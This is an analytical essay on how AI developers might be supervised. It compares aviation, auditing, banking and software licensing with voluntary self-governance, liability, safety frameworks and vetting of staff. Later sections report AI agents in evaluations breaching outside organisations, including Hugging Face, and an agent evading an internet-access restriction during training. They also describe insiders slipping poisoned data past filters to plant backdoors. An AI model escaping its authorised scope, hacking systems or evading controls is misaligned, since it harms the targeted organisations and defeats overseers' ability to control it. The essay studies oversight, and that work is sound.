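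The airlines' good safety record had made all this easier to ignore. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought this success had encouraged a culture that equated compliance with safety. A long run without accidents may mean that supervision is working, or that nothing has tested it yet.

Fines were a weak sanction. By 2015 the FAA was pursuing 13 enforcement investigations against Boeing, which the company settled for $12 million, plus up to $24 million more if it broke the terms. Boeing made more than $80 billion in gross profit over the five years when most of the violations occurred. Losing the authority to issue certificates hurt the company far more. After the crashes, the FAA grounded the MAX and stopped letting Boeing issue its airworthiness certificates, the final approval for each finished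 aircraft. In 2022 it withdrew the same permission for the 787 because of poor production quality.

The FAA returned this permission in a way that other supervisors could copy. From September 2025, Boeing and the agency took turns, week by week, issuing certificates for some aircraft. The FAA (2026) reports that over eight months its findings on production quality were comparable whichever of them issued the certificates, so from 20 July 2026 it let Boeing issue certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again. Few regulators have compared a company's checks with their own so directly. But these certificates concern whether Boeing built each aircraft to the approved design, and MCAS was a flaw in the design itself.

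### Auditors, rating agencies and who pays

An auditor checks a company's accounts for the benefit of investors, but the company pays the auditor. Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Andersen earned about as much from consulting for Enron as from auditing it. At the time, the American accounting profession largely supervised itself, with firms reviewing one another's work.

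The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register audit firms, write auditing standards, inspect the largest firms every year, and discipline firms and individual accountants. The act allowed only two of the board's five members to be accountants, funded the board through a compulsory fee, and barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. Companies still paid their auditors, but the auditors now had a supervisor that neither they nor their clients could choose or dismiss.

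The accounting firm Andersen collapsed because it lost its reputation and its clients left. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, doubts that the threat of collapse still works well, because governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few of them. He notes that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a fine of just $745,000.

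Credit rating agencies, which estimate how likely borrowers are to default, had a similar conflict of interest and much less supervision. Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. Many investors relied on the top rating, AAA, because they could not examine thousands of loans themselves. Scholl explains that if an agency thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had official recognition, but turning down business cost them money immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival.

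Scholl's article is an opinion piece against a market of paid AI auditors, but the official American inquiry into the crisis also put much of the blame on the agencies. Competition lowered standards in this case because the companies chose their own supervisors. Assigning agencies at random would end that choice, but Scholl points out that it would also end the competition that is supposed to make supervisors improve.

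### Named responsibility in British banks

After 2008, British regulators found it hard to discipline the people who had run the failed banks, because committees had made many of the important decisions and no individual was clearly responsible for them. A parliamentary commission recommended in 2013 that banks assign key responsibilities to named people, and the Senior Managers Regime took effect in March 2016. Each senior manager needed a regulator's approval and had a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank broke a rule in a manager's area, the regulators could fine or ban the manager, provided they could show that the manager had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped this requirement before it took effect.

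In the best-known early case, the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. He kept his job. The regulators could cite his own actions, which is much easier than showing that a manager should have noticed what hundreds of other people were doing.

The regime is still the most direct answer to the problem of many hands that Griffin sees in AI development. An AI developer could name one executive as responsible for training data, another for system prompts and another for the use of models inside the company, without first settling what safe practice is. After the unauthorised changes to Grok in 2025, the public could at least have learned from such a statement which executive was responsible for the review process that failed.

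### The attempt to license software engineers

Software engineering is the closest of these occupations to AI development. Texas had reserved the title of engineer for licensed professionals since 1937, and in June 1998 its Board of Professional Engineers voted to license software engineers. Applicants with at least 12 or 16 years' experience, depending on their degree, could skip the examinations if enough practising engineers endorsed them. In *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, Kennedy and Vardi recalled that the board expected substantive improvements in both education and practice, but admitted that they themselves had been sceptical. By May 2002 the state had 44 licensed software engineers.

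Parnas (2002) argued for licences in *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada*. Software had replaced mechanical and electronic components in medical devices, factories and aircraft, and engineers used it to design other products whose safety depended on it. On this view, the public needs at least as much protection when code does the job of a mechanical part as it did before.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, disagreed. Its council called licensing premature in May 1999. In June 2000 the ACM withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society, another professional body, because it thought the committee had become too closely tied to licensing. The ACM feared that people would read a licence as an official assurance that the holder could produce reliable software, an assurance nobody knew enough to give.

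Before the withdrawal, the council had reviewed a report from an ACM task force on safety-critical software. The task force's chairs, Knight and Leveson, later explained its objections to licensing in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002). Some were practical. Every candidate normally had to pass an eight-hour examination that included chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and studying these subjects would leave students little time for computing. Examiners typically took three years to update a test, which was too slow for such a fast-moving field. They used only multiple-choice questions because candidates had legally challenged subjective marking, but such questions are a poor way to judge whether someone can design a safe system. It was also unclear which of the designers, coders, testers and managers on a large project would need a licence.

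Their more serious objection was that licensing would protect hardly anyone. Nearly all states exempted company employees, and companies wrote nearly all safety-critical software. Engineers had no agreed body of knowledge about how to make such software safe. In most states a licence did not name a branch of engineering, so it would not even have shown that its holder knew about software.

Knight and Leveson also worried that licensing would expose software engineers to malpractice claims, which courts had rejected because theirs was not a licensed profession. Juries and insurers might then decide what counted as good practice. They suggested considering other measures, including government regulation, technical standards, better education and independent inspection of the software itself.

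Supporters of licensing eventually got a national examination in 2013, which engineering societies and the Texas board developed, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) counted 81 candidates over the first five sittings and only 19 registrations for April 2018. It ended the examination after the April 2019 sitting.

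The ACM had said that software engineers agreed on too little for a licence to mean much. Examiners had nevertheless written an examination by 2013, but few engineers took it, because those at software companies could usually do the same work without a licence. This is weak evidence about how a compulsory licence would have worked, but it shows that a licence achieves little if it exempts company employees. Almost everyone who trains a frontier model is a company employee, so any proposal to license them would have to remove that exemption.

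### What supervision has needed, and whether AI development has it

Supervision in these occupations has worked best where there is a settled standard of care, outsiders can see failures, and the supervisor has its own expertise and the power to stop work. The failure of the rating agencies, which had expertise and an official role, suggests that supervisors should also be independent. A developer that chooses its own assessors, pays them and decides what they may see would have much the same hold over them as the banks had over the agencies.

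There is no settled standard for how a model should treat a contested subject or how much testing is enough before release. Each developer writes its own model specification and can revise it. Some narrower practices, such as having a second person review each change and logging who made it, are far more settled because they come from ordinary software engineering. xAI's failures in 2025 were partly lapses in these basic practices. Aviation rules go further and require developers to document aircraft software and keep it traceable throughout its life, as Kierans and colleagues point out. A supervisor could hold AI developers to similar requirements now, without any theory of which values a model should have.

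Some kinds of failure are easier to see than others. A plane crash is impossible to hide, and a bankruptcy usually exposes bad accounts in the end. Medical harm is harder to see because patients die for many reasons, and Shipman killed for more than two decades. Grok's posts about South Africa were obvious to anyone who read them, but a slight bias in advice to millions of people might not be noticeable in any one conversation, and a secret loyalty is meant to stay hidden. A supervisor that acted only after visible failures would mostly catch the clumsy ones. Finding the rest would require looking inside the company.

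Expertise is probably the hardest condition to meet. The FAA delegated work to Boeing largely because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best, and that reason applies even more to frontier models, which few people outside the developers know how to build. In 2003 Yudkowsky doubted that government workers could judge an AI design, and his doubt looks reasonable given that the FAA misunderstood one piece of software in a mature industry. But leaving the judgment to Boeing would not have solved the problem. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the MAX's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

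A supervisor's own experts also need managers who will listen to them. In a 2020 survey of FAA staff, 56 per cent of those in the aircraft certification service thought that too much outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. Hiring AI researchers into a public body would help much less if its leaders routinely gave way to developers.

The power to stop work matters most when the possible harm is larger than anyone could pay for. American law caps the liability for a nuclear accident at the amount of insurance available to the industry, but the cap, as Kierans and colleagues observe, does nothing to limit the harm. The threat of a lawsuit is then too weak a deterrent, so supervisors have to rely more on licences and inspections. A supervisor must also be willing to use its power. The FAA left the MAX flying for more than four months after the first crash, and grounded it only after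 authorities in China and Europe had acted.

The obvious time for a supervisor to intervene with an aircraft is before the first passenger boards. A frontier model has no equally clear point for intervention, because its developer may have been using it internally for a long time before release. A supervisor that could only block the release might intervene after much of the important work was done.

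### Supervising before the standards are settled

A critic may object that the other conditions depend on established knowledge that AI development lacks. Auditors have accounting rules and nuclear inspectors have well-understood physics, but nobody yet knows how to train a model that is reliably safe. The ACM's worry would then apply even more strongly, because official approval would imply an assurance that no one could honestly give, and people might trust the model more than they should, as many investors did with AAA ratings.

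However, several regimes began before their standards were settled. Parliament created the medical register in 1858, nine years before Joseph Lister published his work on antiseptic surgery. Congress provided for licensing reactor operators in 1954, three years before the country's first full-scale nuclear power station began operating. Britain's regime for senior bankers did not list everything an executive must do, and left regulators and tribunals to decide case by case which steps were reasonable.

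Courts have also sometimes imposed a standard before an industry agreed on one. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Many tugboats went without one, but the court held that this breached the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. They conclude that voluntary AI standards, such as the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, may already carry some legal weight. If they are right, a developer cannot justify skipping a cheap and obvious test on the grounds that its competitors skip it too.

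These precedents are helpful but limited, because none of the people involved had to prove the safety of something that nobody knew how to make safe. Patients could use the 1858 register to check who was qualified, but not which treatments worked. The register also helped qualified doctors against unqualified competitors. Early reactor operators had to show that they could run a particular machine that engineers already understood fairly well, and the tugboat's owner could simply have bought a radio.

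Early supervisors of AI developers could reasonably require what people already know how to check: responsibility assigned to named people, a record of every change, reviews that no employee can bypass, and honest reporting of test results. They could not yet certify that a model is safe, and they should avoid any label that suggests they can.

Even mature rules can miss serious risks. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification of the 737 MAX had complied with the rules, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took as clear evidence that the rules themselves were flawed. Rules for AI will be newer and probably go out of date faster. Boeing's representatives had no duty to report a serious risk when no rule mentioned it, but AI developers' staff would need a duty to report such risks to the supervisor.

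## Self-governance under ordinary law and competition

One view is that AI developers need no new supervisor. The companies would watch their own staff, as they do now, and courts, customers and competitors would punish those that did it badly. Most software companies have always worked this way. In September 2026 this approach became close to official policy in the United States, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary safety accord. Trump told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

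### The case for leaving it to the companies

A developer's staff know which data they used, can read the model's logs and can repeat a doubtful test the same afternoon. An outsider has to request the data, logs and tests, learn to interpret them and then persuade somebody to act. Inspectors would often depend on the developer's explanation, as the FAA depended on Boeing's explanation of MCAS. Rules in this field also become outdated quickly, as Hibbard's speed threshold did. A company can revise its own rules within days of learning something new, while a legislature may take years.

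A special supervisor could also harm competition. A large company can pay for paperwork and inspections with a small fraction of its revenue, but the expense may keep a small one from competing. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually shape regulation for their own benefit. Even rules that an industry dislikes can help its biggest companies. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used about 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers soon after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, and that Google gained market share relative to smaller rivals.

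Delay does harm too, though the harm is harder to see. If a regulator holds back a model that would have found a dangerous flaw in a hospital's software, the hospital never learns what it missed. Officials who approve a harmful model, however, will have to explain themselves in public, so they have a reason to be more cautious than the public would want.

The worry about small rivals is weaker for frontier models than for websites, because only a few companies can afford to train such models, and a rule that applied only above a high level of spending would exempt everyone else. The points about expertise and speed are much stronger, but they are reasons to involve the developer in supervision, which doesn't require giving it the final decision.

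People who favour self-governance have different reasons. Trump's main reason is the race with China, which he thinks will have a winner and a loser. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the accord the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, regards safety as a matter for engineers more than for lawyers. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports his argument that people build AI systems and can therefore control them, and that market pressure will hold companies to account. But people do not always control what they build, and both OpenAI and Anthropic concede that training can produce behaviour nobody intended.

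On 15 September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argued that each AI lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to slow down when safety requires it. He was responding to Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and had called three days earlier on the industry to "pace the frontier" by coordinating how fast companies make their models more capable. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking other labs to wait, according to Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. Zuckerberg welcomed independent evaluators and suggested that labs use most of their computing power for products for people instead of for AI that improves itself, but he didn't think any of this had to wait for an industry-wide agreement.

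Meta's delay is a fair example, although only Meta knows how much of it was due to safety. It is harder to tell whether the incentives Zuckerberg mentions, mostly customers and lawsuits, are strong enough to restrain a company less inclined to wait.

### Customers and competitors

Zuckerberg expects trust to become one of the main things that distinguish AI models. People will not want an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools) that departs from their instructions, so a lab that neglects this will lose customers. He is probably right about many everyday failures. If an agent deletes the wrong files or leaks a customer list, the customer notices and can switch suppliers. Competitors can also look for each other's faults. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results.

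But an agent that faithfully follows its user's instructions may harm someone who is not a customer and so cannot punish the company by cancelling a subscription. Most of the people whom Grok insulted in July 2025 were in this position. Customers also cannot punish a company for problems they don't know about. A model with a secret loyalty might be just as pleasant and useful as one without it, and customers never see the models that a company uses only internally.

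Competition rewards speed as well as trust. A company that releases a system a month before its rivals may win contracts that last for years, while much of the benefit of another month's testing goes to people who never pay the company. For ordinary products, the law deals with this by making the company pay for the harm it causes others.

### How liability would work

A person harmed by a model can sue its developer, usually for negligence or for selling a defective product. To prove negligence, the claimant must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and caused their loss as a result. In a defective product case, the court focuses more on the product than on how careful the developer was, but the claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If the claimant wins, the developer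 pays damages, and the prospect of paying makes other developers more careful.

Ordinary law has some advantages over a special supervisor. No official has to decide in advance what safe training is, and a court can make a developer hand over internal documents that outsiders would otherwise never see. It can also work quickly. In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI, and the company introduced parental controls about five weeks later. The lawsuit must have contributed to that decision, though it was probably not the only reason.

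That family had the transcripts and knew exactly which product their son had used. Someone who received slightly biased advice from a model would struggle to show that it had changed their decision, and their loss might be too small to interest a lawyer. The developer can also blame others who contributed to the harm, such as a criminal who misused the model or a company that adapted it. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operator failed to take adequate security measures, and they want AI companies to bear similar responsibility for misuse. The EU had proposed a directive on AI liability that would have made some of these cases easier to prove, but abandoned it in early 2025.

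Even a claimant with perfect evidence cannot collect more than the company has. Suppose a disaster would do $10 trillion of harm and the company responsible is worth $1 trillion. A precaution that lowers the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10 billion to the public, but it saves the company only $1 billion in expected damages. If there is also only a one in ten chance that anyone could trace the harm to the company, the saving falls to $100 million.

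More generally, if the precaution lowers the probability of harm by d, the public gains d × H, where H is the size of the harm. The company saves only d × q × min(H, A), where q is the chance that a court holds it responsible and A is the value of its assets. In the example, a company that thought only about damages would refuse to spend $200 million on a precaution worth fifty times as much to everyone else.

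Real executives have broader motives. They would face the disaster too, and some say they entered the field to prevent one. But the calculation suggests that for the largest harms, the threat of a lawsuit adds little to whatever deterrence conscience and self-preservation already provide.

Lawyers have suggested ways around this. A state could require developers to carry insurance, so that an insurer with its own money at stake would ask about their precautions. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators by how well they manage risk, not only by whether they meet minimum rules. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages in smaller AI cases when the same conduct also risked a catastrophe too large to insure. Both ideas would require changes to current law or practice. In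 late 2025, however, several American insurers were asking regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies.

Securities law can make companies disclose risks honestly and still leave most people unprotected. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can sue a company that hides an important risk, so companies have good reason to include such warnings. People who never buy the shares bear the same risk, but the warning gives them no right to sue.

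### Safety frameworks

Customers and courts can address only some of the possible harms, so much depends on developers' own rules. The most important are in safety frameworks. A framework lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for each, and states the safeguards the company will have in place when a model crosses it. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024.

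Staff test a model at intervals and compare the results with the thresholds. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to senior management, which decides. OpenAI's framework has two main levels, High and Critical. The company must have safeguards in place before it releases a model at the High level, and also during development for a model at the Critical level. The development requirement partly covers models that staff use before anyone outside the company knows they exist.

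A safety framework is useful because the company commits itself before it knows how much money a particular model could make. But the company also interprets the commitment and can rewrite it. In April 2025, OpenAI added a statement to its framework that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic made a larger change. Its original policy committed it to pause development if it could not make its models adequately safe, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

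This is a reasonable argument, and Anthropic was at least open about the change. But the change also counts against Zuckerberg's claim that each lab can slow down by itself, because one of the companies most worried about AI had promised to do that and concluded that competition made the promise unwise. An agreement among all the developers might solve the problem, but competitors who jointly limit what they produce could be taken to court under competition law.

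### Boards, a trust and a foundation

A board of directors can hold managers to a framework if the directors are independent enough. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an attempt to ensure that some of them are. The trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, holds a special class of shares that lets it choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. But a large enough supermajority of the other shareholders can change the trust's powers without its consent. Anthropic sensibly added this provision in case the arrangement worked badly, but it means the trustees cannot indefinitely make decisions that nearly all the shareholders strongly oppose.

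OpenAI had an even more powerful board in 2023. A non-profit controlled the company, and its directors had no duty to make money for investors. On 17 November they dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

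The directors gave the staff very little explanation for the chief executive's dismissal, and a law firm's review later concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not a concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. The episode is therefore weaker evidence than people often claim that a safety-minded board cannot restrain an AI company. It does show that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive may be of little use if the staff can all leave together for a rival. It also shows that employees can be a powerful check on an AI company's leaders, although here they used their power to defend one.

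In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the plan, because states supervise charities, but they let it go ahead on conditions. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the company's mission and not shareholders' returns. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on the board. OpenAI must also warn the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

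These conditions are probably the strongest legal restraint on how any frontier developer governs itself. They exist mainly because OpenAI began as a charity, so the two states have no similar power over Google, Meta or xAI. But at first every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the people meant to check the company were largely the people running it. The conditions also would not have stopped 700 employees from threatening to leave.

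### Breaches and pauses in 2026

Self-governance faced its most serious test so far in the summer of 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI published a detailed report in August, alongside an inquiry by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

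The public had no way of knowing about some other incidents for weeks or months. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations that went back to April. In late September OpenAI disclosed that over the summer its agents had probed US government websites, including one belonging to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people.

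An outside inspector might well have missed all this too, but the staff had foreseen some of the danger. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no new security measures followed. Outside researchers who reported flaws in OpenAI's own security also said the company had at first disregarded them. OpenAI's spokesman disputed this, saying the company takes such reports seriously and acted on the researchers' findings immediately, but he conceded that it needs to move faster.

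The account rests partly on anonymous employees, but the newspaper saw the messages. If the account is accurate, it seriously weakens the case for self-governance. OpenAI employees with expertise and access that outsiders lack spotted the problem early, but they had no authority to stop the tests, and nobody outside the company was responsible for listening to them.

OpenAI then took several steps that no law required. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced it had stopped one type of training for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted outside security evaluations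 and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

On 20 September another OpenAI agent got round a restriction on internet access during training. The company stopped that training run, and by 25 September it had announced a pause in other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. A few days later it shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

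These decisions are the best evidence for self-governance. Pauses are expensive for a company whose competitors are still working, and shelving a release is even more expensive. Basu reported that Altman also said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI's framework seems to have had some effect too, because on 1 September the company formally placed Astra at the Critical level and restricted its most dangerous abilities to a small group of testers. Zuckerberg could fairly say that two labs each chose to slow down without an industry-wide agreement.

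But the pauses came after a public embarrassment, when politicians were already asking questions, so they provide little evidence of what the companies would do without that scrutiny. The new escape on 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, suggests that the August pause had not solved the problem. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so the company itself decides when that condition is met. It has also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to its models and staff, who could help if they are independent enough.

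Investors do not seem to have punished OpenAI much for the breaches. In late September it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. A valuation mostly reflects how much money people expect a company to make, and OpenAI's might have been higher without the breaches, but any such effect was too small to see.

### The White House Accord

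On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his administration's preferred term for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed for their companies. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the chief executives of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

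The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to prevent it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator to make its own assessment of the controls.
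- An independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of them and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text creates no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* explains that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but companies face no penalty for ignoring it, and the government gains no new power to fine them or block a model. The text says it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law.

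The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. AP pointed out that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. OpenAI's foundation, for instance, already had a safety committee that could stop a release, which is more than the accord requires.

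The accord may have slightly more legal effect than its critics assume, if Kierans and colleagues are right that voluntary standards count in negligence cases. If a developer had no external auditor and its model caused harm, the claimant's lawyer could point out that six major companies, perhaps including the defendant, had publicly called such controls and audits critical to a safe future. A judge would not have to agree, but the developer would find it harder to argue that an audit was an unusual idea.

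The committees may be less independent than they sound. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who oppose him. Each company also chooses its own auditor, much as banks chose their own rating agencies before 2008.

A more basic limitation concerns the people who program the models. The accord's controls should ensure that a company's technology "behaves as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That aim is sensible for accidents, such as a model unintentionally breaking into someone else's computers, but it does not help when the intention itself is the problem. If an executive secretly told staff to make a model favour his interests, a model that did so would be behaving as intended. The accord might still catch an employee who acted alone,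 because the company would not have intended the change, but an executive with enough control over the board could get past all four layers.

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that in December Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had just questioned Huang at a hearing on Nvidia, said his conduct showed why he could not be trusted and why Congress had to pass laws. One executive's behaviour is weak evidence about a whole industry, but a promise with no penalty for breaking it depends on the character of whoever made it and whoever replaces them.

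CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that officials met the six companies on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee meet by then. Auditors who start by the December deadline may therefore have no minimum standards to audit against for the first month.

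## Vetting, licensing and protecting the individuals who build AI

Whether a company keeps its promises depends on the people who work for it, which is a reason to supervise those people directly. Medicine already does this. A doctor struck off by a tribunal cannot practise at another hospital, because doctors are registered individually. AI researchers face no similar restriction when they move from one developer to another.

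Supervising individuals can mean vetting them before they get access, licensing them or binding them to a code of conduct, and protecting those who report what they see. Staff are vetted because they could be dangerous, but they can also give outsiders warnings that are unavailable elsewhere, which is why whistleblower protection matters. A company that is very worried about the danger may silence those warnings. Critics accused OpenAI of doing this when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

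### Background checks and two-person approval

Insider risk is the risk that someone with authorised access misuses it or is careless with it. At an AI developer, insiders can do things that are very hard to do from outside. Anyone can plant poisoned training text on a public website, but Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, explain that such an attacker cannot control whether the text survives the developer's filters. An employee can study the filters and write text that gets past them. Post-training data mostly comes from private sources, so tampering with it usually requires inside access. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers also check this data less strictly than text from the web. In Anthropic research that they cite, 250 malicious documents could be enough to plant a backdoor in models of several sizes, though all were much smaller than a frontier model.

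Developers could copy the background checks that nuclear plants run on anyone who enters a protected area. *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, Paul Martin's commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, explains why such checks catch less than people hope. A clean record does not prove that someone behaved well in the past, and it starts to go out of date the next day. Under British policy, the highest level of security clearance can run for seven years before a formal review and an ordinary one for ten, which is almost as long as OpenAI had existed at the time of the Hugging Face attack.

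Martin would prefer employers to assess trustworthiness continuously, using personnel files, computer security data, audits and internal investigations, but he admits that this is still mostly an aspiration. Software can detect an employee copying files without permission, but it is much worse at detecting early warning signs, because nobody has good evidence about which behaviours predict harm. This is a serious limitation for AI developers, because slipping a bias into a dataset looks much more like a researcher's ordinary work than copying a model's weights does. Martin thinks colleagues and managers are often the best people to notice a problem, and sometimes the only ones who can, if they know what to look for and trust the people they report to.

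Two-person approval avoids the need to judge anyone's character. Banerjee and Aarne want it for changes to training data, changes to the filters that clean the data, and putting a model into use. If a researcher submitted a new dataset, the system would block it until a second authorised person had approved it. A log that nobody could alter would record who approved what. Before deployment, someone independent would check that the model going into service was the one the company had approved. Staff could also periodically plant known bad examples to see whether the filters still caught them.

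These measures work only if the second person reads what they approve, and xAI's reviewers missed the edit to Grok in February 2025. The measures also take time, and Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that lost productivity keeps many companies from adopting them. They suggest dividing the filters among separate teams so that no ordinary employee understands the whole system, but they note that this gives more power to the few who do. As AI agents take over more of the work, a company will have to decide whether an agent can count as one of the two approvers. If it can, an employee who directs the agent could in effect approve their own change.

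The most ambitious plans for vetting come from efforts to protect models against foreign states. Security Level 5, the highest on a scale devised by researchers at the American research organisation RAND, describes protection that could withstand attacks by the most capable governments. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that two US security agencies design the screening for staff with sensitive access. He concedes that this may require exemptions from employment law and cites nuclear rules as a precedent. Under his plan, no insider could change a model's weights alone, and staff with the most flexible access would work on networks with no outside connection. Government teams would test the defences by attacking the developer with an employee's login details.

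Nevo would also protect the staff, with a clear way to report threats and perhaps special protection for anyone who could single-handedly undermine a system's security. This is considerate towards people whom a foreign agent might bribe or blackmail, but everyone, including them, would be safer if nobody had that ability.

In June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing companies secure the most advanced models. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, this help may include "assisting with personnel vetting". An intelligence agency can find out things about a job applicant that no company could. But it would mostly be looking for spies, so it probably would not have prevented the February edit to Grok, which xAI says was made by an employee who meant to help.

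### How vetting can exclude foreign researchers

On 12 June, a week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Just Security also mentions a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American developers from frontier models.

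Such a ban would remove a large share of the people who build the models. By one estimate, roughly 70 per cent of the leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, and many of them could find work with foreign competitors. A ban might also weaken supervision within companies. Employees whose right to live in the country depends on their job already have more to lose by reporting their employer, and suspicion based on nationality would increase that risk.

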